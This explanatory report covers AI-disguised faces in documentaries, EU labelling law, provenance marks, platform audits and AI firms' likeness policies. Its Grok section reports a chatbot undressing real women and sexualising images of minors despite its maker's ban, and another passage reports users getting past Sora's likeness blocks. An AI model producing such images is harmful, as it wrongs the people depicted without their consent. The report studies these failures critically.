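The answer matters little for Manolache, an actor who agreed to play a machine. But Rahman is a refugee talking about his own life, and the scientists in the film say he is too frightened to speak openly. Viewers who believe the film will mistake his real face for a simulation and discount what they see in it. Isaacs could have corrected this false belief with one line before the credits, without spoiling what came before.

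## What does the law require a label to say, and does the label reach viewers?

Most of these filmmakers could decide for themselves whether to tell viewers about a synthetic face or voice. But since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union (EU)'s main law on artificial intelligence, has required professional users of AI to label any deepfake they make. A large company that fails to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

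### Who has to mark and who has to label

Article 50 gives separate duties to the maker of an AI tool and the publisher who uses it. The maker, or "provider", must ensure that the tool's output carries a mark that software can read. The publisher, or "deployer", must tell people about a deepfake in a way they can see or hear. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, publishers can't rely on the hidden mark alone, because viewers shouldn't need special tools to learn what they are watching. A broadcaster that builds its own face-replacement tool, as the BBC did, has both duties if it distributes a programme made with it in the EU.

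Makers of tools that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the hidden mark, so the duty now covers both old and new tools. The extension didn't apply to publishers, who have had to label new deepfakes since August. They don't have to label deepfakes they made before then, although the Commission encourages it. The rule therefore doesn't cover Netflix's film about Lucy Letby or ITV's film about the liquid bomb plot, which predates the rule by a week.

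Article 50 doesn't require private individuals to label anything. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a family Christmas card with deepfakes on it. The tool's maker must mark the pictures, but the sender doesn't have to label them. The exemption also covers people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from deepfakes counts as a professional.

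An earlier draft seems to have been stricter. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, wrote that under the draft a public deepfake on a matter of public interest might need a label even if an individual had made it. The examples in the final guidelines don't include this requirement. A private person can apparently post a convincing fake of a politician without breaking Article 50, though other laws may still apply. This is a large gap for viewers, because a fake is no less convincing when an amateur makes it.

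### When does a picture count as a deepfake?

The AI Act defines a deepfake as pictures, sound or video made or altered with AI that resemble something that exists, such as a person, place or event, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, divide this definition into four tests, and a deepfake has to meet all of them. The table applies the tests to the nurse who exposed her hospital, if the crew gives her an AI-generated face that belongs to no real person.

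| Test | Question | The nurse's decoy face |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Is the content highly similar to what it simulates? | Yes, it looks like a filmed human face |
| Existence | Does the subject exist, or could it plausibly have existed? | Yes, there could be such a woman |
| Kind of subject | Is it a person, object, place, animal or event? | Yes, realistic invented people count as persons |
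| False appearance | Could the foreseeable audience take it as authentic or truthful? | Yes, because people expect an interview to show the person speaking |

On this reading the decoy is a deepfake, and the broadcaster has to label it even though the nurse's testimony is true. The European Commission distinguishes authenticity, which concerns where content came from and how it was made, from truthfulness, which concerns whether it represents the facts correctly. The nurse's account may be entirely truthful, but the face isn't authentic, and a false appearance of either quality is enough to require the label.

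The producer's good intentions don't matter either, because the fourth test is objective and doesn't require intent to deceive. A producer protecting a source therefore has the same duty as a publisher trying to fool people. The label is for viewers, who can't see the producer's motives and would form the same false belief about the face either way. Because the test doesn't depend on intent, "deepfake" is a neutral word in EU law, as Gramigna argues it should be, and a label doesn't imply that the filmmaker did anything wrong.

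Even realistic content may not falsely appear authentic if the audience doesn't expect authenticity in that setting. For this reason, AI-generated scenery behind real actors in a feature film usually isn't a deepfake. But a publisher has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to watch, not just the average viewer. That includes children, elderly people and others who know little about AI, and content may count as a deepfake even if it would fool only them. This is stricter than asking what a reasonable viewer would believe, which is the test that works best for the journalism codes.

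The second test is the most open to challenge, because the Act refers to "existing" persons and a face that software invented resembles nobody in particular. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) recounts how legal scholars disagreed about such cases before the guidelines came out. The Commission chose the broader reading, which covers such faces, because plausible inventions can deceive people too. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but a producer who relied on the narrow reading would still be taking a risk. The Commission also includes a person's behaviour and performances under "persons", and the interview shows the nurse's own gestures and way of speaking.

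The guidelines also distinguish between replacing a face and blurring one, although only in their examples for toolmakers. Blurring or pixelating a face is standard editing and needs no hidden mark, but "face replacement or substantial facial modification" needs one. The journalism codes make a similar distinction between removing information and adding a face that could mislead.

Some disguises are harder to classify. The Canadian programme *W5* blended a survivor's face with a synthetic one, and nobody has said how large a change is "substantial". The painterly effect in *Into the Deep* might make a face too unlike a recording to pass the first test. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no guidance on whether a caption can stop a picture from being a deepfake, though a clearly labelled decoy may not appear authentic to anyone. A producer couldn't use this argument to avoid captioning a picture,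 because it works only if the caption is already there.

### Why documentaries get no easy exemption

The disclosure duty is lighter for works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. A filmmaker still has to disclose a deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) mentions the end credits as one possible place for the disclosure. Many documentary makers would probably like to use them.

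The European Commission makes it difficult for documentaries to qualify for the lighter duty. It lists inauthentic or untruthful depictions of people, places and events in documentaries among the uses of AI that are likely to mislead. A work qualifies only if its artistic or fictional nature is obvious to its audience, and when a deepfake is both creative and informative, "the informative character should always prevail". The Commission explains that the lighter duty protects freedom of expression and of the arts, but has to stay narrow because the risk of deception remains. This reasoning is sound for factual programmes, because viewers form beliefs about the world from what they see in documentaries and so need the label while they are watching.

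But the Commission also says that some documentaries may count as evidently creative or fictional. Nearly every documentary is both creative and informative, so if the informative side always prevails, very few will qualify. An openly absurd film such as *The End of Times*, which puts Margaret Thatcher in a Colombian family's home videos, has the best chance of qualifying. *09/05/1982* has less chance because it is designed to look like a real reel from 1982 until the directors reveal the trick.

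Under these rules, Morgan Neville would probably have to tell EU viewers about the synthetic voice in *Roadrunner* when they hear it. Channel 4's disclosure at the end of *Will AI Take My Job?* would come too late. Editorial oversight wouldn't excuse either of them, because Article 50 exempts AI-written text that a publisher reviews and takes responsibility for, but has no such exception for deepfakes.

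Altered backgrounds can also need a label. Obscuring a background is standard editing, but using AI to substantially edit the background of a journalistic image can mislead people about the scene. If David France used AI today to change the view from a safe house window, he might have to disclose it. Article 50 wouldn't apply if his artists painted the new view by hand, even though viewers would have the same false belief.

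### What the label has to say

Publishers must disclose that the content was artificially generated or manipulated. They don't have to explain what was changed, why it was changed, or whose words viewers are hearing.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to these duties written by independent experts. It offers a free EU icon built around the capital letters "AI" or a local equivalent. DLA Piper notes that the plain icon is enough to meet the duty. The Code encourages publishers to use versions that add "generated" or "modified", but these are optional.

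According to the law firm Philip Lee, the "partially AI-modified" icon is for human-made material that AI has changed, such as a real photograph with a politician's face swapped in, so it would suit a decoy. Publishers can also put their own words before the plain icon, such as "voices generated with". A producer could therefore write "Face and voice disguised with" before the icon and add elsewhere that the testimony is the nurse's own.

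Signatories to the Code promise to put the label where people will notice it immediately under normal conditions, as Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They also have to embed it in the content, unless the website or app can display it on top. The top corner of a video is one suggested position, and long videos should repeat the label for people who join late or see only a fragment. Audio needs a spoken notice at the start. The European Commission likewise considers an opening notice inadequate on its own if some people will foreseeably miss the beginning. The text at the start of *Welcome to Chechnya* would therefore not be enough for a television broadcast today. France's soft halo helps only viewers who already know that it marks an altered face.

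The BBC's caption "AI-disguised face and voice" would easily meet the requirement if it stayed on screen. Netflix's "Digitally Anonymised" is more doubtful. It appeared at the right times, but it would describe a blur equally well, so it doesn't make clear that the face is artificial.

The legal minimum is a weak test of honesty because it treats an honest decoy and a fabricated witness statement alike. An "AI" icon in the corner satisfies Article 50 whether the crew has only replaced the nurse's face or has also written an accusation for her to speak. The Commission stresses that a label doesn't make unlawful content lawful, so the hospital director could still turn to other laws, such as defamation. But a viewer who sees the icon learns only that AI was involved, and the experiments on continued influence suggest that this would leave much of the accusation's effect in place.

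By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the part of the Code on labels and 103 the part on hidden marks, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories for hidden marks include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several Greek and Lithuanian news sites have signed the part on labels, but the BBC and Netflix haven't. They don't have to sign, as long as they can show authorities that they comply with the law in another adequate way.

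### How the hidden marks work

The hidden mark is a provenance signal, machine-readable data in a file that records how the file was made. No kind of mark is reliable enough on its own, so toolmakers who sign the Code promise to use at least two kinds for most content.

One is signed metadata, a record stored in the file alongside the picture. The tool records that AI generated or altered the content, adds the time and signs the record cryptographically. Software can detect later edits to the record because the signature no longer matches. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) carries an analysis by IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, which concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the Code's description. The weakness of metadata is that a screenshot saves the same picture in a new file,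 without the record.

The other is an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes that the tool makes to the pixels or sound and that a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, though cropping, resizing or converting the file may damage it. Each company's watermark needs its own detector, so a fact-checker with a suspicious clip may have to try several. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

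A detailed provenance record could endanger a disguised witness, because a full editing history might include the original file's name or a small preview of it. The European Commission doesn't require toolmakers to keep a full editing history, and the Code discourages putting private information in the mark. A broadcaster should still check what its software writes into the finished file.

### What happens when someone crops the caption

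Suppose a broadcaster shows the nurse's interview with a caption in the top right corner. A viewer records thirty seconds of it from a screen, trims the wide picture to fit a phone and posts it. Trimming the sides removes the caption, and the new recording doesn't contain the original's metadata. The watermark may survive, but it helps only if the platform checks for that particular watermark. People who see the post will probably think they are looking at the nurse.

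Perhaps nobody in this example has broken Article 50. The broadcaster labelled its programme. It should take reasonable steps to keep the label in place, for example through contracts with distributors, but the European Commission doesn't expect it to plan for strangers spreading the clip beyond the audience it could foresee. The person who posted the clip didn't use AI to make the decoy, so the labelling duty doesn't apply to them, even if they run a professional news account. It doesn't apply to the platform either, because the platform only carried the clip. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to.

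Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and people's rights. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one measure they could take. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't directly require this marking, although official guidance on elections recommends that platforms keep labels on content when users reshare it.

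The broadcaster can put the caption just under the witness's chin, where nobody can crop it out without cutting into the picture of her. It could also add a visible halo around her face. A caption under the chin would be more distracting than one in a corner, but that is worth accepting in interviews with people in danger.

### How often do platforms label deepfakes?

Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They searched each platform for 20 keywords and collected 10,722 posts. Fifteen of the keywords concerned risky subjects, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five concerned AI. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and decided which were deepfakes under the Commission's four tests.

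The study found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from searches on risky subjects. Only 14 of those 43, or 33%, had a platform's AI label. Half of the sampled deepfakes with available view counts had been seen at least 160,000 times.

The 33% is a rough figure because it is based on only 43 deepfakes. By chance alone, the true share for posts like these could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half. The researchers also counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they couldn't identify as synthetic did have an AI label.

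The figure also does not measure how many people broke the law, because some posts dated from as early as 2023, long before Article 50 applied, and private individuals may have made many of the others. The audit shows what people see on these platforms, and most of the sampled deepfakes on risky subjects had no platform label.

In a second test, on 21 September, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to generate 17 pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files to the platforms and waited 24 hours. YouTube received only the eight videos. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table also shows how many of the AI labels in the larger collection of posts viewers could see without opening the post's description.

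| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Labels visible at once | Must users label realistic AI content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% | Video and audio, but not images |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% | Yes |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% | No |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% | Yes |

Few of the labeling failures were due to missing signals. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a provenance signal that the researchers could read with free tools, and 18 of the 23 unlabeled uploads came from those files. TikTok, for example, didn't label either OpenAI file, although both contained signed metadata and a watermark. More files may carry marks after the grace period ends in December, but that won't help viewers if platforms don't read them.

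Platforms also removed most of the original metadata from the files that the researchers posted and then downloaded, though the signals that Google's and OpenAI's detectors look for survived. Someone who downloads a labelled video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore pass on a file with little sign of its origin. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files.

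Labelling seems to be improving. In an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, Instagram labelled only 14% of AI uploads and TikTok about a third. The two tests used different tools, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Neither part of the audit specifically covered disguised witnesses. If a platform recognised the cropped clip of the nurse, it would probably add a general AI label in place of the broadcaster's more precise caption. Viewers would learn that something in the clip was synthetic, but they might think it was her testimony.

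### A law about the person shown

China and California also have laws on marking or disclosing AI content. France has a criminal offence that instead protects the person depicted. As DLA Piper describes it, Article 226-8 of the penal code punishes people who spread AI-made content showing an identifiable person's image or words without that person's consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or expressly disclosed. Sexual deepfakes come under a separate provision.

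The French offence covers spreading the content, so it can apply to someone who crops the label off a fake video of a politician and reposts it. Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't cover that person. But the French law protects viewers less when the people shown have agreed. If the nurse and the volunteer who lent her face both consent, a broadcaster could leave the decoy unlabelled without committing this offence, even though viewers would be wrong about whose face they had seen.

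## What do AI companies let people do with a real person's likeness?

An AI company can set its software to block requests for deepfakes, whereas a law on labels can't stop anyone from making one. The company's terms also cover customers in countries that have no labelling law.

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave and usage policies for what customers may do. OpenAI has a Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) serves a similar purpose for most Claude models. Customers who break a usage policy can lose access, and a filmmaker who wants to alter someone's face with a commercial tool has to start with that policy.

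### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule is the same for a president and a private person. An obvious caricature doesn't need consent, since nobody would mistake it for a recording. Elon Musk refused Alex Gibney an interview, but Gibney's avatar of him would probably be allowed too, because its head is oversized and Gibney tells viewers that the interview is simulated.

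A policy needs both a likeness rule and a ban on deceit. If the nurse had agreed to let the crew invent an accusation in her synthesised voice, the likeness rule wouldn't have prohibited it, but OpenAI's separate ban on deceit would have.

OpenAI also bans defamation, impersonation, non-consensual intimate content and political campaigning. It has no specific exemption for satire, education or documentary. The company may grant exceptions to particular partners after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards, but the only example it gives concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

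Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids impersonating real people to mislead audiences about where content came from. The current version dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". It doesn't list documentaries, but the ban shouldn't affect a properly labelled reconstruction, because that doesn't mislead anyone about its origin. Users also can't make content that falsely appears to come from candidates or officials, including undisclosed synthetic media. The policy has no general rule that the person shown must consent.

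Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating anyone, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. Morgan Neville didn't disclose the synthetic Anthony Bourdain in *Roadrunner*, so this ban would apply if he meant to deceive viewers. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm. That is more than the other companies offer documentary makers, but because the exceptions are at Google's discretion, a producer can't tell from the policy whether her film qualifies.

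Google is less clear about consent. Its policy requires consent for the use of personal data and biometrics only where the law does. Yet its enforcement page, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists using someone's image without their consent as misuse the company looks for. A satirist who depicts a minister without his consent could comply with the policy and still worry that Google would treat the image as misuse.

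SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Its policy, in force since 14 August, forbids deceptive impersonation and "undressing or nudifying real persons". It also forbids portraying someone in a false light, which roughly means giving the public a misleading impression of them. The false-light rule suits altered footage well, because a filmmaker can give a false impression of someone without making up anything they said, as Gibney may have done with the avatar's grin.

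| Company | Is consent required? | Public figures | Satire and documentary | Disclosure and marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, if the result could pass as authentic | Same rule as for anyone | No exemption; exceptions for approved partners | Users must disclose synthetic speech made with its voice tool |
| Anthropic | No general rule | Extra rules for candidates and officials | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction allowed | Users must disclose synthetic media of candidates and officials |
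| Google | Where the law requires it, though the enforcement page goes further | Same rule as for anyone | Possible exceptions, including for documentaries | Users can't pass off AI content as purely human work to deceive |
| SpaceXSI | Where privacy or publicity rights require it | Same rule as for anyone | No exemption | Users can't strip watermarks or provenance data |

These rules mostly concern what users disclose, and they don't guarantee that every picture will carry a mark. European law now requires a hidden mark regardless of the policy. OpenAI's *Service terms* go further for voices. They require express consent before anyone uses the Prompt-to-Voice tool to reproduce a person's voice, and they require users to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. The terms also forbid removing the company's indicators of AI origin, a rule that ConductAtlas dates to October 2026.

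### Refusal, consent or permission with limits

The design of a product determines what people can make with it, whatever the usage policy prohibits. Companies have tried refusing to depict named people realistically, requiring proof that the person shown agrees, and allowing depictions while marking them and forbidding harmful uses.

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that the company's video app, Sora, tried to block depictions of public figures unless they had joined a feature called characters. According to iAfrica, users joined by scanning their own faces, and could then choose who could put them in videos. They could withdraw that permission at any time, and could see and delete any video that included them, even someone else's unfinished draft. Sora added visible and invisible provenance signals to every video.

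Sora gave users a lot of control over their likeness, though less than David France gave the people in *Welcome to Chechnya*, who approved their scenes before anyone else saw the film. Sora users could review a video only after someone had made it, and deleting it didn't remove copies that others had already saved. Users who let everyone use their likeness also hadn't agreed to any particular script.

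OpenAI's blocks on using a person's likeness in Sora without consent failed at first. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had never opted in. In October 2025, OpenAI promised better protection in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies.

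Dead people can't opt in. After users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his estate complained and OpenAI paused depictions of him. The company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but concluded that public figures and their families should have control (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos*, 2025). Families have good reason to object to mockery, but an estate can also refuse an accurate portrayal and approve a flattering false one, so its permission is poor evidence that a film is honest.

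OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the date for ending developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The app's downloads had peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a narrower focus and a shortage of computing power, so the closure isn't evidence that asking for consent had failed.

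Companies also use weaker forms of consent. To animate a photograph of a friend in Sora, a user only had to attest that the friend had agreed, which an abusive former partner could do as easily as anyone. Meta (2025) has a stronger check for people who want AI pictures of themselves. Its software compares the photographs they provide with live photographs they took during set-up, to verify that both show the same person. BGR's *Meta Might Be Scanning Your Photos Without You Knowing* quotes a clause in Meta's terms about pictures of other people. Users agree not to upload images of anyone they know to live in Illinois or Texas, unless they have legal authority to consent on that person's behalf. Both states have laws on biometric data, but people in other states have just as much interest in how their faces are used.

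OpenAI's image generator was more permissive about famous people. Under OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), it could often depict a public figure from a written description, and public figures who objected could opt out by filling in a form. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by the company's head of model behaviour at the time, explained that OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment. An opt-out list leaves room for satire, which few politicians would consent to, and it works reasonably well for people whose agents and lawyers know about it.

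It works much worse for everyone else. In July 2026, Meta's new image model, Muse Image, let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta didn't notify the people depicted, who had to opt out if they objected. Meta said it had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections wouldn't stop a realistic picture of someone at a party she never attended, which might be harmless or might lose her a job. The talent agency CAA called for "clear, documented consent", and SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out.

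Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Meta withdrew its AI image feature three days after launching it, saying it had "missed the mark". Meta was wrong to treat a public account as permission, because someone who posts holiday photographs publicly hasn't agreed to appear in scenes that strangers invent.

Refusing all requests to use a real person's likeness protects that person even when the user is dishonest, but it blocks Gibney as well as fraudsters. Requiring consent suits the nurse and her volunteer, who can both be asked, but it lets powerful people veto criticism. Allowing use within limits leaves room for criticism, but it requires trusting users and whoever checks on them.

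### No rule for disguises

None of the four usage policies mentions altering a person's appearance to protect them. A labelled decoy is probably compatible with all four, because the nurse and the volunteer have agreed to it and the label tells viewers that the face isn't the nurse's. But the producer, and any software that decides whether to help her, has to infer this from rules about impersonation.

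In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI told users not to edit pictures of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. This wording could rule out edits that protect people. Suppose a human rights group wants to replace the faces of forty protesters in a photograph before publishing it, but can't find them all to ask. Taken literally, the rule would require the group to leave the protesters recognisable or use another tool. The 2026 wording is better because it restricts *using* someone's likeness, and fully replacing a face removes the likeness.

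SpaceXSI forbids "materially misrepresenting" identities and evidence, and a cautious reader might apply that to any decoy face, even a labelled one. Sora had an optional setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept their identity broadly consistent. That was sensible protection against ridicule, but a disguise has to change a person's appearance enough to hide their identity.

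The omission is a little surprising, because AI companies have had examples for years. OpenAI contributed one of the eleven case studies that Leibowicz and Cardona compared for Partnership on AI, and the same collection included the BBC's disguised alcoholics. Leibowicz and Cardona recommend that companies document their decisions about difficult cases. Synthesia, which makes AI video software, gave some examples in its own case study. It checks content when users create it, and places some videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency in a "gray zone" between obviously harmful and obviously harmless material. A published decision about a disguised witness would help a documentary maker more than another general ban on deception.

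Large broadcasters can build their own tools, as the BBC did. A small production team is more likely to depend on a commercial service, and if the service refuses, the team may have to go back to blurring.

### What happened with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and it did. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had also published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating its maker's own ban on sexualising children.

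The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, used AI to help classify them, and judged 12,995 (65%) to be sexualised. It then applied that share to the total. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) adds that the group estimated around 23,000 images of children.

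With a sample that large, the 65% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only about a hundred images in the sample. A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so they couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok invented. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images and doesn't show how many people were victims.

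xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without paying, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports. A subscription fee does nothing for the woman in the photograph. On 14 January the company said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) says this applied to every user on X, while SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) describes a ban on undressed images only where they are illegal.

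By then Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation into X. In June, months after xAI's pledge, Grok's own website still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, which disappeared only after inquiries about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Very little of this depended on deceiving anyone. Grok's own account posted the pictures on X, so people who saw them there had good reason to know that AI had made them. The women were still wronged because their bodies were used without their consent, and disclosure can't make up for that even when it makes an altered picture honest.

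### Do the tools refuse deceptive requests?

The tests of Grok provide more evidence about sexual content than about deception. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined Grok through its mobile app, website and X account, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", citing safety failures, poor age verification and failing content moderation. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from the last week of December 2025 and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The researcher, Bouchaud, also saw no apparent guardrails against material usable for propaganda or disinformation.

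Both tests covered a single product with an unusually bad record, so they are a poor guide to other tools. They also measured harmful results, which a company can avoid by refusing almost everything. A better test would give several tools matched pairs of requests. One request might be for fake secret footage of a named politician admitting to a bribe, and the other for an obvious, labelled satire of the same politician. A good tool would refuse the first and help with the second. Counting both harmful results and wrongful refusals would show whether a company's tool can recognise deception or just refuses requests that name famous people.

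### The stolen faces

Someone can misuse an influencer's likeness even if the influencer has never used an AI tool. In June 2026 Ashley Hetherington, an American influencer, posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. In October an Instagram account called Raven posted what looked like Hetherington discussing Canadian job losses and American tariffs. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) reports that the account had taken the first 21 seconds of her video, added an AI voice and redrawn her lips to match. It then played the clip forwards and backwards to fill 200 seconds.

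This is almost the reverse of a protective alteration, because Raven kept Hetherington's face and replaced everything she said. Most of the picture was a real recording, so a viewer looking for a fake face would have seen a mostly real one. Steel compared the pixels in the two videos on a scale where 1 means identical, and found a match of 0.90 for her hair and 0.84 for her eyes, but only 0.61 for her mouth.

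Raven belonged to a network of at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between 7 August and 4 November they posted 3,201 videos, which got 22.1 million views. Most were about Canada, and videos about the country's trade war with the United States got 71% of the views. The most-watched story, about a 48-hour ultimatum from Donald Trump, was invented. The network used one clip of another creator, Andrei Jikh, for six scripts. In one he appears to say that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States.

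Steel concludes that someone outside North America almost certainly runs the network, but doesn't know the motive. The accounts had no visible way of making money. The operators may have been testing what people would watch, which would explain the contradictory scripts at least as well as a campaign for one side would.

Nobody in the network disclosed the use of AI. TikTok applied its own label to only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, whereas Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on a third of risky deepfakes across four platforms. Every usage policy in the table forbids this kind of impersonation, but each policy covers only that company's own tools and deters only people who mind losing an account. Once the videos were online, the creators and their viewers depended on TikTok and Instagram to act, and on 11 November all 293 accounts were still active.

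## How should an AI system weigh a request to alter a real person's likeness?

Suppose the crew who interviewed the nurse upload the footage to a commercial AI system and ask it to replace her face. A BBC producer doing the same job can phone the nurse, meet the volunteer who is lending her face, decide where the caption goes and take any doubts to an editor. The AI system usually has only the files and what the user types. It can't confirm that either woman agreed. It can put a caption in the picture, but the user can crop it out before anyone else sees the video. In a close case, the system normally has nobody to ask.

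The system also receives the same request from many people, whereas a producer decides about one nurse. If the system agrees to put one woman's face on another, it will agree for everyone who words the request that way, including someone who wants to make a colleague appear to confess to a theft. Its designers therefore have to consider the effects of giving all these people the same answer.

A little arithmetic shows what this depends on. Let p be the share of people making a request who will misuse the result, b the average benefit to an honest user, and h the average harm from a misuse that a refusal would have prevented. Helping everyone does more good than refusing everyone when

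(1 − p) × b > p × h, or p < b ÷ (b + h)

If one misuse does four times as much harm as one honest use does good, helping does more good than harm as long as fewer than one in five users is dishonest. If the harm is 99 times as great, the limit is one in a hundred. Nobody knows these numbers for real requests, but the formula shows why a system can reasonably disguise a witness on little evidence and should demand far more before faking a confession. It also shows why asking users questions is useful, since an answer that separates honest users from dishonest ones lets the system treat them differently. The formula doesn't account for alterations that wrong a person however much good they do for others.

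### Honesty to the user, complicity towards everyone else

An AI system that makes a decoy face for the crew doesn't deceive them, because they asked for a false face and know they have one. Its honesty towards them depends on whether it tells them, for example, that it smoothed the nurse's frown or that her hands could still identify her. If it refuses a request, it also has to give the true reason. If it claims to be technically unable to do something that a rule forbids, it misleads the user even when the refusal is right.

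*How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (2025), Flattery's post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, separates the production, distribution and viewing of a deepfake and examines who distorts the facts at each stage. In its main example, Doug fakes a video of a politician, Ethel, laughing at racist jokes, and posts it. Hank believes the video and shares it. Both posts deceive people, but only Doug is dishonest, because Hank didn't distort the facts as he understood them. If Doug had used an AI system to make the video, the system would have helped produce the lie he told.

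Philosophers call this kind of involvement complicity. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. The book distinguishes complicity from joint wrongdoing, in which every participant bears full responsibility, and from looking the other way, which may contribute nothing. It grades contributions by factors including how proximate, reversible and frequent they are. By those measures, an AI system that made fakes for people like Doug would be deeply involved. It would make the picture that deceives, nobody could take the picture back once it was online, and the system might do the same for thousands of other users.

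Boult (2024) concludes in *Epistemic Complicity* that an accomplice needn't share the wrongdoer's aim. He must contribute voluntarily, and he must also know, or be culpably ignorant, that he is contributing and that the act is wrong. Boult adapts Lepora and Goodin's example of a man who drugs his husband with sleeping pills so that he can go out with a secret lover. The doctor who prescribes the pills is complicit if he is the lover, but also if he disapproves and just wants the fee. He isn't complicit if he reasonably believes that the pills are for the man himself.

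A rival account by Christopher Kutz requires the accomplice to intend to play a part in a shared plan. An AI system would rarely qualify, since it is doubtful whether software has intentions of that kind. Boult's account wasn't written with AI in mind, but it is more useful to a company designing a system because the company can apply it without deciding whether software has such intentions. If the system doesn't ask an obvious question that would reveal that Doug means to pass off his video as real, the company can't plead ignorance.

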